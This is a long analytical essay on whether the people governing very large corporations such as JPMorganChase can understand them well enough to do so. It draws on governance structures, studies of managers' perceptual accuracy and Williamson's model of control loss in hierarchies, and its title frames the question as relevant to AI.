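# Can anyone understand a large corporation well enough to govern it? The limits of corporate governance and what they imply for AI

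## The question and the people who govern a large corporation

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person, separate from its owners and employees. It can own property, sign contracts, borrow money and be sued, and it carries on after its founders die. Corporate governance is the set of offices and rules through which people direct a corporation and hold its managers to account. The owner of a small company can usually see what is happening by walking round the workshop. In a very large one, the people in charge see only a small part of what happens, and since at least the 1960s economists, bankers and politicians have wondered whether anyone understands these firms well enough to govern them. People now ask much the same about AI systems, whose developers cannot fully explain how they work.

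The American bank JPMorganChase, for example, had 318,512 employees in 66 countries at the end of 2025, not counting contractors, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Its assets were $5.1 trillion on September 30, 2026, up from $4.4 trillion nine months earlier (JPMorganChase, 2026). Legally, the bank is made up of many companies. *Are the Biggest Banks Too Complex?* (Emmons, 2012), a talk by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, listed 3,391 subsidiaries at the end of 2011, a number that will have changed since.

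A week has 604,800 seconds. If Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, never slept and divided that time equally among his staff, each of them would get a little under two seconds. If he worked sixty hours a week, each would get about two thirds of a second, or some 35 seconds a year. Companies outside banking have the same problem. Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025* gives a workforce of 662,942 at the end of that year, or 602,659 without the Chinese joint ventures, so even the headcount depends on what one counts as part of the firm.

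### Who decides what

Shareholders own the company. JPMorganChase had about 2.7 billion shares outstanding in January 2026. Shareholders elect the directors, vote on a few large matters such as mergers, and can sell their shares if they are dissatisfied, but they cannot give orders to the staff.

The board of directors appoints the chief executive, sets his pay, can dismiss him, and approves the company's strategy. JPMorganChase had eleven directors at the end of 2025, judging by the percentages it publishes on their backgrounds. Dimon, the chief executive, is one of the eleven and chairs the board that oversees him.

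Executives run the business, and can do so because employees accept their authority. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) cites two classic accounts of this authority. Ronald Coase wrote in 1937 that an employee agrees, for pay, to obey an entrepreneur's directions "within certain limits". Herbert Simon formalized this in 1951. Under his definition, a boss has authority when the worker lets the boss choose what the worker does from a set of actions the worker finds acceptable. Neither account requires the boss to know how to do the work.

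Auditors are outside accountants who check a company's figures. JPMorganChase's *2025 Form 10-K* (2026) reports that the bank's managers assessed their own controls over financial reporting and found no material weakness for 2025. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the audit firm, then examined those controls itself and reported to the board and the shareholders. Because this work is narrow, an auditor can vouch for the accounts of a reckless or badly run business.

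Regulators are public officials who set limits on what the firm may do. JPMorganChase has several. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the whole group, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises the main bank, and two other bodies supervise the stockbroking business. British authorities supervise the London subsidiary, and the European Central Bank supervises the German one with two German authorities. The Federal Reserve runs a yearly stress test, a simulated crisis, and uses the result to decide how much capital the bank must hold against losses. It can also restrict a group's activities or demand changes in its management, and if deficiencies persist, it can make the group sell its banks.

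Almost any two of these groups have an agency problem, in which one needs the other to act in its interest, but the other knows more and wants different things. Directors have this problem with executives, and shareholders have it with both. Despite it, all these people try to govern the firm, which means setting its aims, choosing its leaders, detecting departures from those aims, and correcting or stopping them.

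### Three kinds of understanding

How much must they understand to do that? "Understand" can mean several things, and a scandal from the American mortgage crisis shows how they differ.

In about half of the American states, including Illinois, a lender must prove its case in court before it can take a borrower's house. A mortgage-servicing company usually prepares the papers, including an affidavit whose signer swears to have personally reviewed the documents. After the housing crash, defaults swamped the servicers, and some ordered employees to sign without checking anything. According to Emmons, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he had signed about 500 affidavits a day for ten months.

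Detailed understanding means being able to say how the firm's work is done, step by step. The people at the signing desk had it because they knew how the papers arrived, who signed them, and what nobody read. Predictive understanding means being able to forecast what the firm will do when conditions or instructions change. An analyst who had never handled a file might have had it if she knew that defaults were climbing much faster than staff numbers and could work out that some part of the process would fail. Supervisory understanding means knowing enough to notice a serious failure in time and get it corrected, which in this case would have taken very little knowledge. Five hundred affidavits in an eight-hour day leaves less than a minute for each, so anyone who saw that figure and knew what the signers were swearing to could tell that the review was not taking place, without knowing mortgage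 law or the company's software.

The figure did not lead to an internal correction soon enough, if at all. GMAC Mortgage stopped foreclosures in 23 states in September 2010, when it was already facing lawsuits over wrongful foreclosure. In February 2012, five large servicers agreed to change their practices in a $25 billion settlement with state and federal governments.

Regulators now ask the largest banks to predict how their own collapse would unfold. Each must file a resolution plan, or "living will", that sets out how it could fail without public money and without destabilising others. JPMorganChase's *2025 Targeted Submission* (2025), the public part of its latest plan, reports that regulators found a shortcoming in the previous one in June 2024, when the bank had been writing such plans for over a decade. The shortcoming was in the bank's ability to forecast its own failure, including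 the unwinding of its derivatives (contracts whose value follows the price of something else), and to update that forecast promptly as markets moved. The bank believes it has since fixed this.

The same planning also shows that people cope with 3,391 subsidiaries, a count that may now be out of date, by picking out the few that matter. In its 2019 plan JPMorganChase listed 24 "material entities", units critical to its operations, down from 30 two years earlier, according to *‘Living wills’ show some G-Sibs will be simpler to resolve*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. This makes the task far smaller, provided that whoever draws up the list knows where the risks are.

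### The sceptical argument

The case against anyone's being able to govern such a firm has four premises.

1. No person can hold in mind how a large firm works.
2. What reaches the top is incomplete and distorted.
3. Firms do things that nobody intended.
4. Governing well requires understanding.

Therefore nobody governs large firms well.

Premises 1 and 4 nearly yield the conclusion by themselves, and premises 2 and 3 block the obvious objections. An executive who cannot know the firm at first hand might rely on reports, but not if they are distorted. She might instead rely on the firm to carry out its plans, but not if it does things that nobody planned. Another objection is that premise 1 concerns a single person, while many people govern a firm and together know far more than any one of them. The sceptic has to answer that they cannot combine their knowledge well enough, because they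 would have to share it through the same faulty channels.

The economist Kenneth Boulding stated a strong form of premise 2 in a lecture to the American Economic Association, published as *The economics of knowledge and the knowledge of economics* (Boulding, 1966). He said that almost all organisational structures tend to give their decision-makers false images of the world, and that the larger and more authoritarian the organisation, the better the chance that those at the top would be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". He thought this was perhaps the most fundamental reason to suppose that the returns to size must eventually diminish. That conclusion is fairly modest, because it concerns efficiency and allows that somebody may govern a large firm tolerably well.

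Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further, arguing that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. An organisation is uncontrollable in their sense when those in charge can no longer take effective action because they lack the information to diagnose what is wrong. The argument builds on Boulding's remark through a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson. Their support is a computer simulation, so the conclusion depends on their assumptions about how messages decay.

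After the financial crisis of 2008, the theorist's worry that no one can understand a large corporation well enough to govern it became a political one. Phil Angelides had chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009 to investigate the causes of the crisis. He told Wilkie (2012), in *Regulators Ignoring Dodd-Frank Rules That Allow Them to Break Up Big Banks*, that the biggest banks were "too big to manage, too big to regulate, too complex to understand", and he wanted regulators to use their new legal powers to break them up. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in December 2011 had already asked whether anyone could understand or unwind trillion-dollar institutions that operate in as many as 100 countries.

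Angelides's 2012 statement is hard to reconcile with his own commission's findings. According to Breslow (2013), in *Phil Angelides*, the commission's January 2011 report concluded that the crisis was avoidable. When he presented the findings, Angelides blamed the leaders of finance and government, who he said had ignored warnings and "failed to question, to understand, and to manage" the risks (*Remarks by Phil Angelides*). People can be blamed for failing to understand something only if they could have understood it. Either "too complex to understand" was a politician's exaggeration, or Angelides had come to think by 2012 that blaming individuals was misguided.

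Some bankers have said similar things about themselves, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. During a Swiss investigation into money laundering, Stuart Gulliver, then chief executive of HSBC, complained that it was "not reasonable" to hold him responsible for what all 275,000 of the bank's employees did. Campbell reports the remark in *Can anyone be expected to manage a modern bank?* and thinks it plausible that no one could manage a bank of that size. Scholars have been more cautious. Baxter (2012), in *Betting Big*, found no conclusive argument for or against big banks and doubted that any simple measure would contain the danger they pose.

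### The reply that governing needs less

The main reply is that much of this is true but premise 4 is false. Directors who want a bank never to need public money can set that aim without knowing how its clerks reconcile accounts. They can dismiss a chief executive whose results they distrust without being able to do his job. A regulator can forbid a bank to enter new lines of business until it has repaired its controls, and leave the repairs to the bank.

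The objection is that "understanding" means different things in premises 1 and 4. Surely no one understands JPMorganChase in detail, since dividing a chief executive's week among its employees gives each of them two seconds. But it is not plausible that governing well requires detailed understanding. Premise 4 is much more believable if it means supervisory understanding, but premise 1 must then mean that nobody can know enough about a large firm to notice a serious failure in time. The arithmetic about a chief executive's week does not show that. The economist Arnold Kling overlooks the same distinction in *Too Complex to Manage* when he infers that if bankers cannot understand their businesses, regulators cannot either. That follows only if both need the same kind of understanding.

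Campbell writes that the first supersonic fighters were close to unflyable, because human reflexes were too slow to control them, until engineers put a computer between the pilot and the airframe. He cannot see what the equivalent would be for a bank and suggests going back to simpler banks. A defender of large firms could reply that budgets, trading limits and internal audit have long been the equivalent, because they let a few people control a firm they could never run directly.

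Another version of the reply leaves the judging to outsiders, so it asks even less of those in charge. Emmons reports the big banks' argument that they have passed a "market test", since shareholders who disliked the way these companies were run would change it. He was not persuaded. He said that most of the giants would have failed in the crisis without government support, and that their shareholders had done badly over long periods. The second complaint is now outdated, at least for JPMorganChase. JPMorganChase's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows a return on equity of 24 per cent for the second quarter of 2026, though a $4.6 billion gain on Visa shares helped. Emmons also objected that shareholders can discipline bad managers partly because a rival may buy the company and replace them, and he could think of no buyer both able and allowed to take over a megabank.

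The sceptic can answer all this well by granting that detailed understanding is unnecessary and rebuilding the argument on supervisory understanding alone. The argument then depends mostly on premise 2. Directors and regulators can't notice a failure without some sign of it, and most of the signs they get come from the people they are supposed to be checking. In the GMAC case, one number would have been enough to reveal the failure. The two sides disagree about how often such a number reaches someone with the power to act on it, and whether it arrives before the lawsuits begin.

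## What managers know about their own firms

A chief executive has time to see only a small part of a large firm each week, but managers also learn from reports, colleagues and long experience, so this limit does not show how much they know. Since the 1970s researchers have tried to measure that knowledge, usually by asking managers about their businesses and comparing the answers with records. The results bear on premise 1, the claim that no person can hold in mind how a large firm works, but less directly than they seem to, because some concern the market outside the firm and others concern facts that a manager could look up in a minute.

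### Where a chief executive's time goes

Porter and Nohria (2018), in *How CEOs Manage Time*, followed 27 chief executives of large companies for thirteen weeks each. The companies' annual revenue averaged $13.1 billion, so they were far smaller than JPMorganChase. Each executive's assistant recorded the executive's time in fifteen-minute blocks, around the clock, and regularly checked the record with the executive, which produced nearly 60,000 hours of data. Earlier researchers had either watched a few people for a few days or surveyed many people briefly. Henry Mintzberg observed five chief executives for a 1973 study, and Raffaella Sadun surveyed 1,114 by telephone every day for a week in 2017.

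The executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average. Fortune (2018) reports that they spent 72 per cent of that time in meetings and scheduled 75 per cent of it in advance. They spent 70 per cent of their working time with employees, 5 per cent with board members and 3 per cent with customers.

The employees the chief executives met were mostly other executives. At least one direct report was present for 46 per cent of the time they spent with insiders, and they spent another 32 per cent with a wider group of senior managers, often called the top 100. If those two shares do not overlap, 22 per cent is left for everyone else, or a little under ten hours a week.

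A chief executive therefore learns about the firm mainly from the people who run it for her, and she has an agency problem with every one of them. Outsiders who might contradict their account get little of her time. According to BloombergQuint's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings*, chief executives spent 55 per cent of their meeting time with their firm's own senior executives, 3 per cent with customers and 1 per cent with suppliers. In a separate study, described in VoxEU's *How do CEOs spend their time?*, chief executives spent 42 per cent of their time with insiders only and 16 per cent with outsiders only. Most spent less than five hours a week with outsiders only, though this varied widely between individuals.

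Porter and Nohria also found that chief executives spent more time with their direct reports when they had more confidence in them. An inspector would instead spend the most time where she had doubts, though the executives' approach may be a sensible way to get work done. When the executives met again after some time in office, their most common regret was not setting high enough standards in choosing those direct reports.

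All 27 chief executives had attended a Harvard workshop for new appointees, and people who have held the job for ten years may spend their time differently. The data also predate the pandemic, which changed how people meet. More importantly, the diaries record who was in the room but not what anyone learned. An hour with a candid plant manager may teach an executive more than a month of scheduled reviews. The diaries therefore show that a chief executive cannot understand her firm in detail through personal observation, though few people would have claimed she could. They don't show whether she knows enough to notice a serious failure.

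### What managers say when researchers check

The early studies of managers' accuracy began as an attempt to improve a questionnaire. In 1967 Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch argued that firms do better when their organisation suits their business environment, but they measured both by asking managers, and other researchers wanted to check the answers against independent data. Tosi, Aldag and Storey (1973) asked 102 middle and top managers from 22 firms in thirteen industries how uncertain their environments were, then compared the answers with indices of volatility calculated from the firms' financial reports and industry statistics. The correlations ranged from -0.29 to +0.07. A correlation of +1 would mean that the managers' answers rose exactly in step with the index, 0 that the two were unrelated, and a negative figure that managers in calmer markets tended to report more uncertainty.

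Downey, Hellriegel and Slocum (1975) questioned 51 division heads in one conglomerate. They compared the answers with three volatility indices and an index of competitiveness, and the correlations ranged from -0.24 to +0.21.

Neither team concluded that managers had no idea how unstable their markets were, although the results, taken at face value, showed that. Tosi and his colleagues blamed the questionnaire, and Downey's team doubted both the questionnaire and their own indices. Sund's *Perceptual Accuracy, Knowledge Calibration and Performance in the Context of Environmental Issues* reviews later work, which has mixed results. Snyder and Glueck (1982) calculated volatility as Tosi's team had and found that it agreed closely with the opinions of stockbrokers' analysts. That suggests the index was measuring something real, although analysts read the same published accounts that the index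 is calculated from. Keats and Hitt (1988) had two judges rate what companies wrote about their environments in their annual reports, and found that the ratings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with archival measures. Doty and colleagues (2006) tested several explanations for the gap between managers' perceptions and archival measures. They thought the evidence for real error or bias was "possibly stronger" than the evidence that the two were measuring different things.

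Whichever explanation is right, these studies provide little evidence for or against premise 1. They tested managers' views of the market, not of the firm, and a manager can misjudge her market while knowing her factory thoroughly. At most, the studies bear on predictive understanding, because forecasting what a firm will do requires some idea of the conditions it will face.

Payne and Pugh (1976) reviewed scores of studies in which researchers had asked people to describe the structure and culture of their own organisations. Members of the same firm disagreed so strongly that Payne and Pugh thought the average answers meaningless, and the answers matched objective measures only weakly, except on the firm's size. Opinions also varied with job and rank, and senior people generally had the more favourable view. So the people with the most power to correct a failure seem more inclined than their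 subordinates to think that things are going well.

Managers at the same level disagree too. *How variation in management perceptions affects organizational performance* covers manufacturers, service businesses, and non-profit organisations in education and health care. It reports that members of the same management team differed more than expected in how they rated their organisation, and that greater disagreement went with worse performance. The disagreement could be a cause or a result of the poor performance.

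John Mezias and William Starbuck's *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* (2003) looks back on two decades of research that asked managers for plain facts. In one study, they asked managers on executive MBA courses for, among other things, the sales of their own business units. About 35 per cent of the answers were very accurate, with errors below 11 per cent. Another 35 per cent were too low by 75 to 100 per cent, and 24 per cent were too high by 200 to 4,800 per cent. Managers with more job experience were no more accurate.

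*How well do you know your company* (Vermeulen 2008) reports an average error of about 476 per cent in managers' estimates of sales and concludes that managers usually "have no clue" about the numbers that describe their business. That average is misleading because an underestimate can be off by at most 100 per cent while an overestimate has no limit, so a few very high guesses dominate. If Vermeulen's average covers the same group, the quarter who guessed too high must have given figures averaging roughly nineteen times the true one.

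It is hard to believe that so many managers were that ignorant. An answer 100 per cent too low is about zero, and anyone who runs a business unit knows that it sells something. Errors this large look more like confusion over units of measurement, such as writing 40 for 40 million, or disagreement about which sales belong to the business unit. That would also explain why experience did not help, since experienced managers can misread a question as easily as new ones. This is a guess, and some managers were surely wrong about their sales. But the study supports a weaker claim than Vermeulen's, that about a third of managers knew a basic fact about their own unit precisely and that it is unclear how much the others knew.

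In the second, more troubling study, a very large company had told Mezias and Starbuck that its top priority was improving quality. According to Vermeulen, it had sent managers on courses, set up a quality department in every division and issued quarterly quality reports. About 74 per cent of the managers expected large increases in their own rewards if quality rose. The company measured quality in "sigma", a scale on which a higher number means fewer defects. When the researchers asked managers for their own department's figure, seven in ten said they did not know, and those who answered were wrong by 715 per cent on average. Across the whole study, the share answering "I don't know" ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, presumably depending on the question.

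The managers who had estimated their sigma did much better when asked instead what percentage of products had errors. Almost seven in ten came within 50 per cent of the right figure. That is at least about a fifth of all the managers asked, since some who did not know their sigma might well have known roughly how many products were faulty. Part of the trouble is the sigma scale itself. One step on it can mean a tenfold difference in the number of defects, so a small mistake in sigma implies a huge error in the defect rate.

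### How far to trust the measurements

Mezias and Starbuck, among the harshest critics of their own field, pointed out that many questionnaires ask for interpretations when they seem to ask for facts. Two managers may both know that their industry grew by 10 per cent, but one will call it dynamic while the other, used to growth of 30 per cent, calls it static. Other questions, such as how much planning has added to profits, have no factual answer. When Mezias and Starbuck tried out a standard academic question about whether an organisation was "organic" or "mechanistic", one manager replied, "Do you mean do we grow it or do we make it?"

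The records that researchers compare with managers' answers also have faults, so a manager who disagrees with them may be right. Researchers usually define a firm's market by official industry codes, but only five of the 70 managers in Mezias and Starbuck's study could match their own market to such a code. The others gave descriptions such as "alkaline batteries" or "emergency health care", and many thought they competed in one city or region, while the codes cover the whole United States. A 1977 check of Compustat, a widely used database of company accounts, found a 30 per cent error rate in its figures for research spending.

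Few senior managers will answer such questions, so samples are small. Mezias and Starbuck ran simulations to find out how many managers they would need to relate errors to their causes by regression, the usual method. They had expected to need 150 or 200, but even with 1,000, regression gave less reliable estimates on average than treating every cause as equally important. This weakens any claim about why some managers are more accurate than others. It matters less for the finding that their answers vary enormously, which doesn't depend on regression.

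Maule and Hodgkinson (2003), in *Re-appraising Managers' Perceptual Errors*, questioned the findings from research on how people make decisions. They asked whether managers' confidence matched their accuracy, whether a judgement on a continuous scale tells us much about a choice between a few options, and whether the researchers had the right standard for a correct answer. The second question matters for governing. A manager who puts her unit's sales at $40 million when the true figure is $60 million is wrong by a third, but she may still know that sales fell last year and missed the target, and act on that.

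In the GMAC case, one employee signed about 500 affidavits a day. An executive who believed the number was 300 (40 per cent too low) or 800 (60 per cent too high) could still have worked out that nobody was reading the documents. For someone supervising a firm, the size of an error matters much less than whether it leads to a different conclusion.

Several studies have found that the average of many people's estimates can be quite accurate even when almost every individual is wrong. Mezias and Starbuck therefore complain that researchers who average a management team's answers make managers look better informed than they are. This complaint is fair when the question is what a single person can know, as it is in premise 1. But boards and executive teams govern as groups, so the average may be the better measure of what they know.

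A group gains less from pooling its estimates when its members make the same mistakes. If *n* people make unrelated errors of typical size *s*, the average of their estimates has an error of about *s*/√*n*. With eleven people, the size of JPMorganChase's board, that is less than a third of the individual error. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the error of the average becomes *s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). With *r* at 0.5, averaging eleven estimates removes only about a quarter of the error, and adding more people barely helps. Directors who rely on the same presentations are likely to share errors, as are executives who share the favourable view that Payne and Pugh found among senior people, so either group may agree closely and be badly wrong.

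### Employees who mapped their own organisations

None of these surveys asked how the work gets done, so they don't show whether managers understand it in detail. *Moving off the Map* (Huising, 2019) studied people whose job was to find out. It followed six teams in five organisations. Four were Fortune 500 companies, in natural resources, high technology, durable products and consumer goods, and the fifth was a regional insurer. Each team had to redesign a major operation, such as making a product, serving customers or processing claims. Of the 52 team members, 48 took part in the study. Team leaders had picked strong performers with relevant expertise, and members averaged about 14 years with their organisations. More than half were managers or directors.

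Before a team could redesign an operation, it had to map the whole chain of activities. Members watched colleagues work and asked them about it. They recorded who did each task, what information and tools that person used, how long it took, where the work went next and what happened when someone found an error. Huising interviewed and observed the teams and analysed the documents they produced.

The maps surprised them. One member said that "it was like the sun rose for the first time". They had known their own part of the operation and had assumed that someone higher up was looking after the whole, but the maps showed no such person. The operation was mostly an accumulation of local repairs, each sensible when somebody made it, and people whose job was to hold the process together where it did not fit. A manager who had assumed that someone had set up a process on purpose concluded that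 it was "a series of random events that somehow came together".

This is the best measured evidence so far for premise 1, at least for detailed understanding. Experienced and capable people did not know how their own operations worked from end to end. The executives above them probably did not know either, since those executives had commissioned the maps.

But the same study shows that a team can come to understand one operation in detail by going to look at it. Nobody had done so before because nobody's job required it. Huising's teams did not try to map an entire company or keep such a map current as the work changed, so the study doesn't show whether anyone could. The operations may also have been less wasteful than the study suggests, because Huising relies largely on the accounts of teams that were assigned to make radical changes and so had good reason to notice waste. Whatever the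 state of their operations, four of the five organisations were in the Fortune 500.

When the projects ended, 25 of the 48 went back to their careers, some to promotions. The other 23 moved into jobs in organisational change, 13 permanent and 10 temporary or on contract, although many had been on secure and successful paths. In Huising's account, they had come to believe that their old central jobs had less influence than they had supposed, and even helped to reproduce the problems shown on the map. One manager lamented having created many of those problems. Skill in redesigning operations was also in demand, which may explain some of the moves, and some people may have enjoyed the project more than their old jobs.

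The people who left had discovered that colleagues had made up the existing arrangements and could change them. "We made it up," one said to those who objected. "We'll make it up some more." They left because they wanted to make changes from a place where they could see more of the system, not because they had concluded that the firm was beyond anyone's control. A sceptic could still take their departures as a sign that well-placed managers cannot steer a large firm, and would have some grounds, since only half of the projects moved towards wider use in their organisations.

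### Whether wrong beliefs do harm

A manager who knows she is unsure of a fact about her firm can ask someone, while one who is wrong and certain sees no need to. Pillai (2010), in *Managers' perceptual errors revisited*, argues that the consequences of inaccurate knowledge depend on how well managers' confidence matches their accuracy, which psychologists call calibration. In the quality study, the many managers who said "I don't know" were well calibrated. They were ignorant of a priority their company had spent years promoting, but they were unlikely to base a decision on a false figure, and they could find the right one in a quarterly report.

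Sund tested the idea on 254 directors of Swiss hotels, about 12 per cent of those he approached. He told them that forecasters had predicted an increase in the number of elderly people in Switzerland between 2006 and 2025, and asked how likely the increase was and how sure they were. He treated the increase as certain, which is reasonable because most of the people concerned had long been born. Many directors gave probabilities well below 100 per cent, and some of them were confident in their answers. More accurate directors tended to run better-performing hotels, though Sund calls the evidence mixed, and calibration showed no link with performance. This is disappointing for Pillai's argument, but a single question about demographic change is a narrow test of it.

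Sund (2016) also found that hotel managers judged an issue more accurately when it mattered strategically to their business. Managers can sensibly ignore things that don't matter, so a survey on topics chosen by researchers will make them look worse than they are. Overconfidence did not vary with importance in the same way, and Sund thinks it may be a personal trait. If so, paying more attention to an issue will not reduce overconfidence, and boards have to deal with it when they choose a chief executive.

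The quality study doesn't fit this reassuring view well. The company had declared quality its top priority and promised rewards for it, yet most managers could not give the figure. Perhaps they followed quality through customer complaints and returned products and ignored the official measure, or perhaps quality was a priority mainly on paper. The leaders could not have told which from the existence of the courses, departments and reports, and understanding a company well enough to supervise it requires being able to tell.

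Some researchers doubt that accuracy is worth much. *The high cost of accurate knowledge* (Sutcliffe and Weber, 2003) surveyed top executive teams and compared their views of the market with their companies' later financial results. Companies whose executives were moderately accurate did better than those whose executives were very accurate or very inaccurate. Companies also did better when their executives interpreted events positively but did not have a strong sense of being in control. Sutcliffe had written in 1994 that an accurate map of the environment may matter less than "some map that brings order to the world and prompts action". Precise information takes money and time to gather, and by the time it arrives the moment to act may have passed.

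This is plausible for strategy. A company deciding whether to enter a market needs to know whether demand is growing, but may gain little from knowing the exact rate. But Sutcliffe and Weber measured how well executives knew their market, not their own firm, and firms that succeed with a rough idea of their competitors may still need a precise idea of whether staff are doing what they have sworn to do. Their results are also averages over companies in ordinary times, so they may not reflect the rare, ruinous failures that the people governing a firm most need to catch.

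Mezias and Starbuck recommend training managers, correcting their misperceptions, and building organisations that can tolerate the misperceptions that remain. Correcting a misperception requires accurate information. The managers who did not know their error rates could have looked them up, but a chief executive learns about the firm mainly from her direct reports and other senior managers, so she usually has to ask the people whose work she is judging.

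## How information is lost or filtered on its way to the top

A chief executive's direct reports have usually heard about a problem at third hand. A clerk tells her supervisor, the supervisor tells a manager, the manager puts a line in a monthly report, and the chief executive may read a shorter line some weeks later. Information can be lost along the way because honest people misunderstand, forget and abbreviate, or because someone with something to lose withholds the news or makes it sound better. Either would make it true that what reaches the top is incomplete and distorted (premise 2). A clearer reporting form may reduce honest mistakes, but it will not get managers to report news they are afraid to share.

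### Honest loss

The classic evidence that people lose information without meaning to deceive anyone comes from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who published experiments on retelling in 1920 and 1932. One person passed a story or an argument to a second, who passed it to a third, and so on. Bartlett concluded, in a passage reprinted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, that opinions turned into their opposites, events changed places, and "names and numbers rarely survive intact for more than a few reproductions". In a version with pictures, eighteen people in turn redrew an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. A manager who garbles a report in this way will not warn its readers, because he does not know he has garbled it.

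*Bartlett revisited* describes a later test with lists of words. When one person recalled the same list several times, the number of correct words stayed constant, but when the list passed from person to person, that number fell markedly. People also "recalled" words that fitted the list but had never been on it. The number of these false words stayed about the same along the chain, so they made up a growing share of the words recalled. If the same thing happens to business reports, an executive at the end of a long chain hears less of what happened, and a larger share of what she hears is plausible but false.

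But Ost and Costall point out in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett never held without qualification the view that memory always fails, though psychologists often credit him with it. The people in his chains also had no way back to the original, as people in firms do. An employee can forward a file, and a computer copies a number without changing it. The closest thing in a firm to Bartlett's retelling is probably the summary. A manager who turns forty pages into one keeps what seems important to her, and her boss cannot see what she left out.

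### Williamson's model

Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used Bartlett's results to explain why firms do not grow forever. He argued that when a firm adds a level of managers, facts from the shop floor must pass through one more person to reach the top executive, and that because she was already fully occupied, she can take in news from the new parts of the firm only by giving up detail about the old ones. Her instructions lose detail on the way down for the same reasons. Williamson used the term control loss for the part of a superior's intentions that is not carried out because it is lost between levels. In his account, control loss occurs even when every subordinate shares the boss's goals exactly, and it is worse when they don't.

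He measured control by α, the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. A firm with n levels has n − 1 links between the top and the bottom, so if α is the same at every link, the share carried out at the bottom is α^(n − 1). With α at 0.9, that share is 81 per cent in a firm with three levels and 53 per cent in a firm with seven.

Williamson then put this into a formula for the firm's net revenue:

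Net revenue = P(αs)^(n − 1) − w₀ · s^n/(s − β) − r(αs)^(n − 1)

Here s is the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager, so the bottom level has s^(n − 1) workers. P is the price of a unit of output, and r is the cost per unit of everything except wages. The wage of a bottom-level worker is w₀, and β, which is greater than 1, is the ratio of each level's wage to the wage one level below. A worker whose efforts served the top's aims completely would make one unit, so the firm makes (αs)^(n − 1) units. The three terms are therefore sales, the wage bill and other costs. (The wage term leaves out a small correction, which would not change the answers below.)

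Suppose each manager has five subordinates (s = 5), each level earns one and a half times as much as the one below (β = 1.5), a worker's wage is 1 (w₀ = 1), and each unit sells for 2 more than its non-wage cost (P − r = 2). The table gives the firm's net revenue at two values of α.

| Levels | Workers at the bottom | Net revenue, α = 0.90 | Net revenue, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
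| 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 25 | **4.8** | 9.4 |
| 4 | 125 | 3.7 | 36 |
| 5 | 625 | −73 | 125 |
| 6 | 3,125 | −774 | 372 |
| 7 | 15,625 | −5,714 | **650** |
| 8 | 78,125 | −36,873 | −2,492 |

When α is 0.90, the most profitable firm has three levels and 25 workers at the bottom. When α is 0.95, it has seven levels and 15,625 workers at the bottom. Size is limited because each worker costs the firm about 1.43, including part of the managers' pay, and earns it 2 times the share of his work that serves top managers' aims. Once that share falls below about 71 per cent, the firm loses money on every extra worker. If α were 1, the share would never fall and the firm could grow without limit.

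This example weakens the sceptic's use of the model in two ways. First, raising α by five percentage points makes the most profitable firm 625 times larger, so Williamson's argument implies a limit that rises sharply when managers get slightly better at passing things on, rather than a particular size at which firms become unmanageable. Second, the most profitable seven-level firm still loses about a quarter of its leaders' intentions (0.95^6 is 0.74), a loss its owners would accept because the profit from growth outweighs it.

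JPMorganChase's 318,512 employees would need about seven levels if every manager had eight subordinates. About 94 per cent of the top's intentions would then reach the bottom if each level carried out 99 per cent of its superiors' intentions (α = 0.99), and 53 per cent if each carried out 90 per cent. It is hard to tell which figure is closer to the truth, because superiors' intentions are not recorded in a form that researchers could check against the work. Even a reliable average would not distinguish minor losses from serious ones. If a quarter of a bank's work fails to serve its leaders' aims, that quarter may be pointless meetings, or it may include a trader who is hiding a loss.

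### Fewer levels or smaller teams

If every link loses some information, a firm could remove links by giving each manager more subordinates. But the manager then has less time for each subordinate, so α falls. With a hundred workers and ten people per manager, the firm needs ten managers and one person above them, which makes three levels and two links. With five people per manager, it needs twenty managers, four people above them and one at the top, which makes four levels and three links.

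Suppose that α is 0.95 with a span of five. Three links then preserve 0.95³, or 86 per cent. The flatter firm's two links preserve more than that only if α is above about 0.926 with a span of ten, so doubling the size of each team must reduce control by less than about two and a half percentage points per link. If the work needs close attention, control might fall by more than that. The taller firm would then be better informed, but it would also have to pay fourteen more managers.

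### Objections to the model

Most of the argument about Williamson's model has concerned whether the loss of control must build up from level to level. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that this depends on whether employees know when they are being watched. Suppose they do know, and work only at those times. A supervisor who is watched four days in five will supervise only on those four days, so his subordinates will work even less than he does. The loss multiplies down the hierarchy, much as Williamson supposed. But Calvo and Wellisz found that if employees cannot tell when they are being watched, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the size of the firm.

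Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this result needs bold extra assumptions, and they cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. Even if the result holds, it concerns effort. Surprise inspections can make people work harder, but they do not help people hear correctly, so information would still be lost through honest mistakes. Surprise inspections also let a superior see something that has not passed through the levels in between, though Calvo and Wellisz were not concerned with this use.

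In 1980 the economists Marris and Mueller made a more direct challenge, with a model in which good monitoring can reduce errors as messages travel and a firm can grow without limit or loss of efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. That is true if the copyist has only the previous copy, but a middle manager often has other sources. If a plant that has never made more than 1,000 units a month receives an order for 10,000, its manager can telephone to ask whether someone added a zero, whereas Bartlett's volunteers had no one to check with. The two pairs also disagree about whether errors add or multiply, but this makes little difference in a hierarchy of realistic height. Six links that each lose 5 per cent lose 26 per cent in total if the losses multiply and 30 per cent if they add.

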